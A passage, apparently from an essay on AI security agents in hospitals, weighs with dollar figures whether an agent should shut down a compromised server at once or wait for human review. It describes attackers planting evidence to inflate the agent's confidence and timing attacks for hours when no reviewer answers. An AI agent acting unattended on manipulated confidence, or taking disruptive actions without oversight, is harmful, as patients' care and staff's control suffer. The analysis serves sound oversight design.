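For the laptop, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth the wait, so the agent should isolate the laptop and let someone check soon afterwards. For the server, a perfect reviewer saves $150,000 on average, but one who is no better than Anthropic's testers is worse than none, because the hospital has to wait and still gets most of the wrong shutdowns. Review breaks even when r is 40%.

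The answer changes if the agent is nearly always right. With p at 99%, shutting the server down at once costs an average of $5,000, while waiting costs at least $198,000, so unattended shutdowns seem justified when the agent's confidence is high and accurate. But if attackers have staged the evidence behind a third of these confident verdicts, the true p is 66%, even though the agent still reports 99%. Acting at once then costs an average of $170,000, while waiting for a perfect reviewer costs $132,000. Because planted evidence raises the agent's confidence, there is good reason not to use that confidence to decide whether to ask a person. In this example, the reviewer would have to catch at least 78% of the wrong shutdowns to be worth the delay.

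Dollars are a crude measure here, because either mistake could delay someone's treatment. A hospital might do better to start with a smaller step, such as phoning the engineer on duty and blocking the server's internet connections while keeping it available to staff inside.

That assumes an engineer is on duty. A small rural hospital, which the executive order is meant to equip with these tools, may have nobody to answer at three in the morning. If waiting until eight raised D to $1 million, the expected cost of waiting would be $500,000 even with a perfect reviewer, twice that of acting at once. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what the agent should do when nobody answers, and an attacker can choose to strike then.
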